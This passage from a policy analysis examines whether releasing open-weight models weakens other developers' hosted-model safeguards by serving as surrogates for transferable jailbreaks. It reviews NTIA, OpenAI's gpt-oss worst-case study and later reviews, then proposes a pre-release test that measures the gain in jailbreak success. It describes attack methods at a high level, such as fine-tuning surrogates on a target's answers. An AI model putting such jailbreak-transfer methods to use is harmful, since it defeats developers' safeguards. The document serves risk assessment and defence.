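| It is greater for large general-purpose models than for other technologies and smaller models, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters | Unclear. Lin and colleagues' attack transferred well from a model with 8 billion parameters, but gpt-oss-120B was a better surrogate than smaller models in another study |
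| It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already public | Only if the new model helps attackers more than the surrogates they have |

The second condition works well for direct misuse, because small models generally contain less information about weapons and write worse attack code. It works less well for surrogates, because a surrogate only has to resemble the target in the relevant ways. The third condition is sensible for a decision about one release, but it allows small increases in risk to add up over a series of releases. NTIA warns against taking it to mean that distributing an unsafe model is wise if equally unsafe systems already exist.

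In its chapter on public safety, NTIA writes that experiments with open weights can reveal new ways for attackers to exploit hosted models. Its reasons are that people can manipulate an open model more easily and that a hosted model may have some of the same properties. Its evidence is Seger and colleagues' account of the 2023 experiment, cited in a footnote.

The chapter then introduces the two risks that NTIA assesses. Open models could help people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and they could help people find and exploit software flaws. One sentence in the passage on cyberattacks covers using open models to exploit other AI models. It lists poisoning their training data, hiding instructions in their inputs and extracting data from them, but not jailbreaking them to get forbidden help.

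NTIA also calls for research comparing the risk from jailbreaking future closed models for help with CBRN weapons with the risk from modifying open ones. This comparison would be useful, but it treats the two as separate routes, so researchers could complete it without finding out whether open models make the jailbreaks easier. In a footnote to the chapter, NTIA puts the cost of removing Llama 2-Chat 13B's safeguards at less than $200, but it gives no figure for how much that model would save someone attacking GPT-4.

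NTIA's choice to give little weight to attacks on hosted models was defensible in 2024, when its only evidence was a secondhand account of one experiment. It is harder to see why NTIA didn't ask anyone to look for more evidence.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI's study of its own gpt-oss models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), is the most thorough published test of marginal risk before an open release. The researchers played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology (with a web browser) and in hacking.

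Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with other open models and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. In biology, it scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. In hacking, it never beat o3, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk small. According to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, a summary from 5 August 2025, the findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

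For biology, the study's baseline was a version of o3 that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues used it to represent the most that an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This assumes that a determined attacker can get past all of o3's safeguards. If so, no surrogate could make o3 easier to attack, and the comparison can't show any harm to its safeguards.

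The assumption can also make direct misuse of gpt-oss look less important. On a test made up of long questions about making biological threats, OpenAI's released models score about 0% because they refuse to answer, while the retrained gpt-oss beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. So gpt-oss adds a lot compared with an o3 that refuses, but nothing compared with one that doesn't. A real attacker is between these two cases because they can jailbreak o3 some of the time, with some effort. Another reason Wallace and colleagues thought the added risk was small is that three existing open models did about equally well on this test.

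For hacking, they used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the time. A jailbreak would have added very little capability, so ignoring surrogates made sense. That reasoning would not hold for the hosted models of late 2026, which have much stronger cyber skills and stricter safeguards.

Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have misjudged the risk. They warn that gpt-oss may have effects in areas they didn't measure. They also judged marginal risk by test scores alone, and they suggest that ease of fine-tuning or the rate of false statements might matter too. They could have included the model's value to someone attacking another company's model. They cite the experiments by Jones and colleagues on combining models, but they did not test gpt-oss as a surrogate or test what someone could do with gpt-oss and o3 together.

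### A developer's own threshold

Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful counterfactual uplift (help they couldn't otherwise get) towards creating known biological threats. This threshold includes a marginal-risk test, since it depends on what novices could do without the model.

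A test of this kind has the same problem with a changing baseline. If open releases make hosted models easier to jailbreak, novices can get more help from those models, and a new model of a given ability provides less counterfactual uplift. The new model could then fall below the threshold partly because earlier releases had weakened other companies' safeguards. OpenAI could avoid this by fixing the baseline at a set date, but it would then sometimes restrict a model that gave novices little they couldn't already get.

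The threshold also measures only what a novice can do with the model under assessment, not any help that model gives with jailbreaking other companies' models.

### Two reviews from 2026

Casper and colleagues describe 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, from choosing training data to tracking models after release. None of the 16 is about attacks on other developers' hosted models. Casper and colleagues cite Angell and colleagues' work on why jailbreaks transfer, but only as an example of how distillation can undermine a model's own safety.

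The omission can't be due to ignorance, because the paper's 22 contributors include Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 work that warned about transferred jailbreaks, and Zico Kolter, who helped run the experiment behind it. A more likely reason is that the paper covers only technical safeguards specific to open-weight models. That scope excludes the hosted developer's classifiers, and nobody knows of a safeguard that would make A's model a worse surrogate without making it less useful to everyone else. So the omission is not evidence that the contributors think the problem is small.

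Casper and colleagues also reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025. Only OpenAI's report, for gpt-oss, described tests of tampering with the model, and none of the ten mentioned releasing the model in stages. Since most of these developers don't report tests of how people might modify their own models, it is unsurprising that they don't report tests against other companies' models either.

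The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) has two sentences on the problem. They state it more clearly than NTIA did because they mention monitoring, but they don't estimate how large the problem is.

The table compares these assessments:

| Assessment | Does it mention attacks on other developers' models? | Does it require evidence about them? | Does it measure them? | Do they affect the verdict? |
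|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, in a list of research that open models made possible | No, though step 4 would if an analyst named the threat | No | No |
| NTIA, 2024 | Yes, in one sentence and a footnote, plus a sentence on other ways to exploit AI models | No | No | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's threshold for High capability in biology, 2025 | No | No, only evidence of what the assessed model gives novices | No | No |
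| Wallace and colleagues, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Casper and colleagues, 2026 | No | No | No | They give no verdict on releases |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Yes, in two sentences | No | No | They give no verdict on particular releases |

Half of these assessments mention that a release can weaken other developers' safeguards, but none measures the effect. Measuring it might not have changed their verdicts, since one more surrogate model could turn out to make no difference. But without a measurement, the assessments shouldn't be read as finding that the effect is small.

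### The six steps for an attack on B's model

Here is how an analyst could apply the method to A's planned release, with B's hosted model as the target:

| Step | What the analyst should establish | What people know so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | A skilled person with a few thousand dollars wants help with a task that B's model can do and no open model can. They develop jailbreaks on A's weights and send B only the best | Such attacks have worked on several companies' hosted models, but not in tests limited to tasks of this kind |
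| 2. Existing risk | How often such people succeed with every older open model but without A's | The cost of one kind of direct attack on four hosted models |
| 3. Existing defences | How well B's refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and bans stop them | B knows much of this. Outsiders mostly see only the refusals |
| 4. Marginal risk | How many more attacks succeed, on the same budget, when they also have A's weights | Nothing published for any release |
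| 5. Ease of defence | How quickly B can block the new jailbreaks, what that costs, and how much a warning would help | What classifiers cost one developer to run, but not what repairs cost |
| 6. Uncertainty | How attackers respond to lower costs, how soon B replaces its model, and how soon someone publishes a better surrogate | Very little |

In step 2, this entry uses a different baseline from the original method. Kapoor and colleagues use the risk that would exist without any open models, which is the right baseline for a law covering all open models. Developer A can withhold only its own weights, so the baseline for its decision has to include everything others have already published.

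The entry also covers only the use of A's model as a surrogate. Kapoor and colleagues criticize researchers for lumping different cyber threats together, and say that writing malware needs a separate analysis from finding software flaws. By the same logic, an analyst should make separate entries for using A's model to write jailbreaks and for using it alongside B's model. When the two models are used together, step 3 would mostly concern B's monitoring rather than its refusals.

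### A test before release

Step 4 has the least evidence, but A could help gather some before releasing its model. NTIA worries that evidence of an open model's risks may arrive only after its release, when it is too late to restrict the model. Here the evidence could come earlier, because A already has the weights and B already has the safeguarded model they would be tested against.

In a pre-release test, A would let testers use the model on secure machines a few weeks before publication. The testers would first build attacks on the best existing surrogates and try them on B's model with all its safeguards running. They would then repeat the exercise with A's model added to the collection but with no increase in the total budget. The result is

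gain from A's model = success rate with A's model in the collection − success rate without it

The testers should use the whole collection because A's model could add successes even if it isn't the best surrogate. They have to keep the budget the same because a real attacker who spends time on A's model has less time for the others.

The test would need far more requests than most transfer studies have used. Suppose attacks from the older surrogates succeed on 15% of requests, and adding A's model would raise this to 20%. If the testers used different requests in each round, they would need about 900 per round for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a false-alarm rate of one in 40. If they used the same requests in both rounds, they would need about 280, assuming that A's model adds successes on 7% of requests and the thinner budget loses them on 2%. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues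 sent each hosted model 40 attacks, so a difference of 5 percentage points would have been two successful attacks.

A tougher version of the test could follow OpenAI's study, in which Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss both as users would receive it and after training it to be as dangerous as they could make it. Testers could similarly train A's model on B's harmless answers, which made surrogates more effective in Angell and colleagues' experiments, and then use the resulting model to build attacks. They would have to do the same with the older surrogates. If these improved just as much, A's release would add nothing for an attacker willing to do the extra training.

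A could still release the model if the testers found a large gain. The testers could give B the successful jailbreaks, and A could wait a few weeks while B retrained its classifiers on them. The testers could then search again to see whether B had blocked a whole family of jailbreaks or only the examples it received.

### Objections to requiring the test

The most obvious objection to requiring these tests is that most would find nothing. If attackers already have dozens of surrogate models, a typical new one will add little, yet every developer would have to delay its release to show this. A regulator could limit the requirement to models that closely resemble a hosted model or are unusually hard to jailbreak, though this would miss some cases.

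B also has a conflict of interest, because it may be competing with A for customers and the requirement would give it a say in when A releases its model. B could cooperate slowly or ask for repeated tests. An outside body such as AISI would have to run the test to a fixed deadline, after which A could release the model even if B had not finished its repairs. Even then, a Chinese company might refuse to give unreleased weights to testers chosen by a Western government, and American companies would probably be just as reluctant to give theirs to Chinese testers.

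There may be many B's. If testers tried A's model against ten hosted models, and each test had a one in 40 chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.975^10 ≈ 22%

They could reduce this by setting a stricter standard for each test, but they would then need more requests or miss more real increases.

Another objection is that a rule covering only open releases would be unfair. NTIA uses marginal risk partly to avoid rules that are stricter for open models than for alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Some attacks need only a model's written answers, so an attacker could also develop them on a hosted model whose developer rarely bans anyone. The rule could still be justified if practising on their own machines proved much cheaper or safer for attackers, which the test would help to show.

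Kapoor and colleagues object to a related kind of rule, which makes developers responsible for what people later do with their models. They write that open developers would find such obligations very hard, and perhaps impossible, to meet because they can't monitor that use. This is a strong argument against holding A liable for every jailbreak that someone develops on its weights. It has less force against a test that A completes before publication and that creates no later duties.

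The hardest objection to answer is that the result may not last, because A's weights stay public while attack methods improve. Testers who had only the older GCG attack would have concluded that Qwen3-8B was almost useless for attacking Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the newer AGR attack, using the same surrogate, usually worked. A comparison with older surrogates partly addresses this, because a better method may also improve attacks that use them. But nobody has checked whether surrogates keep the same ranking when the attack method changes.

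Because much is unknown about how the test would perform, it makes sense to try it voluntarily before requiring it. OpenAI and Google could run it without another company's permission, because both release some models with open weights and host others. OpenAI, for example, could run the test on its next open-weight model with its own hosted models as targets. The result wouldn't measure the cross-firm cost, which excludes effects on A's own services, but it would show whether the test can detect a difference between surrogates and how much it costs to run.
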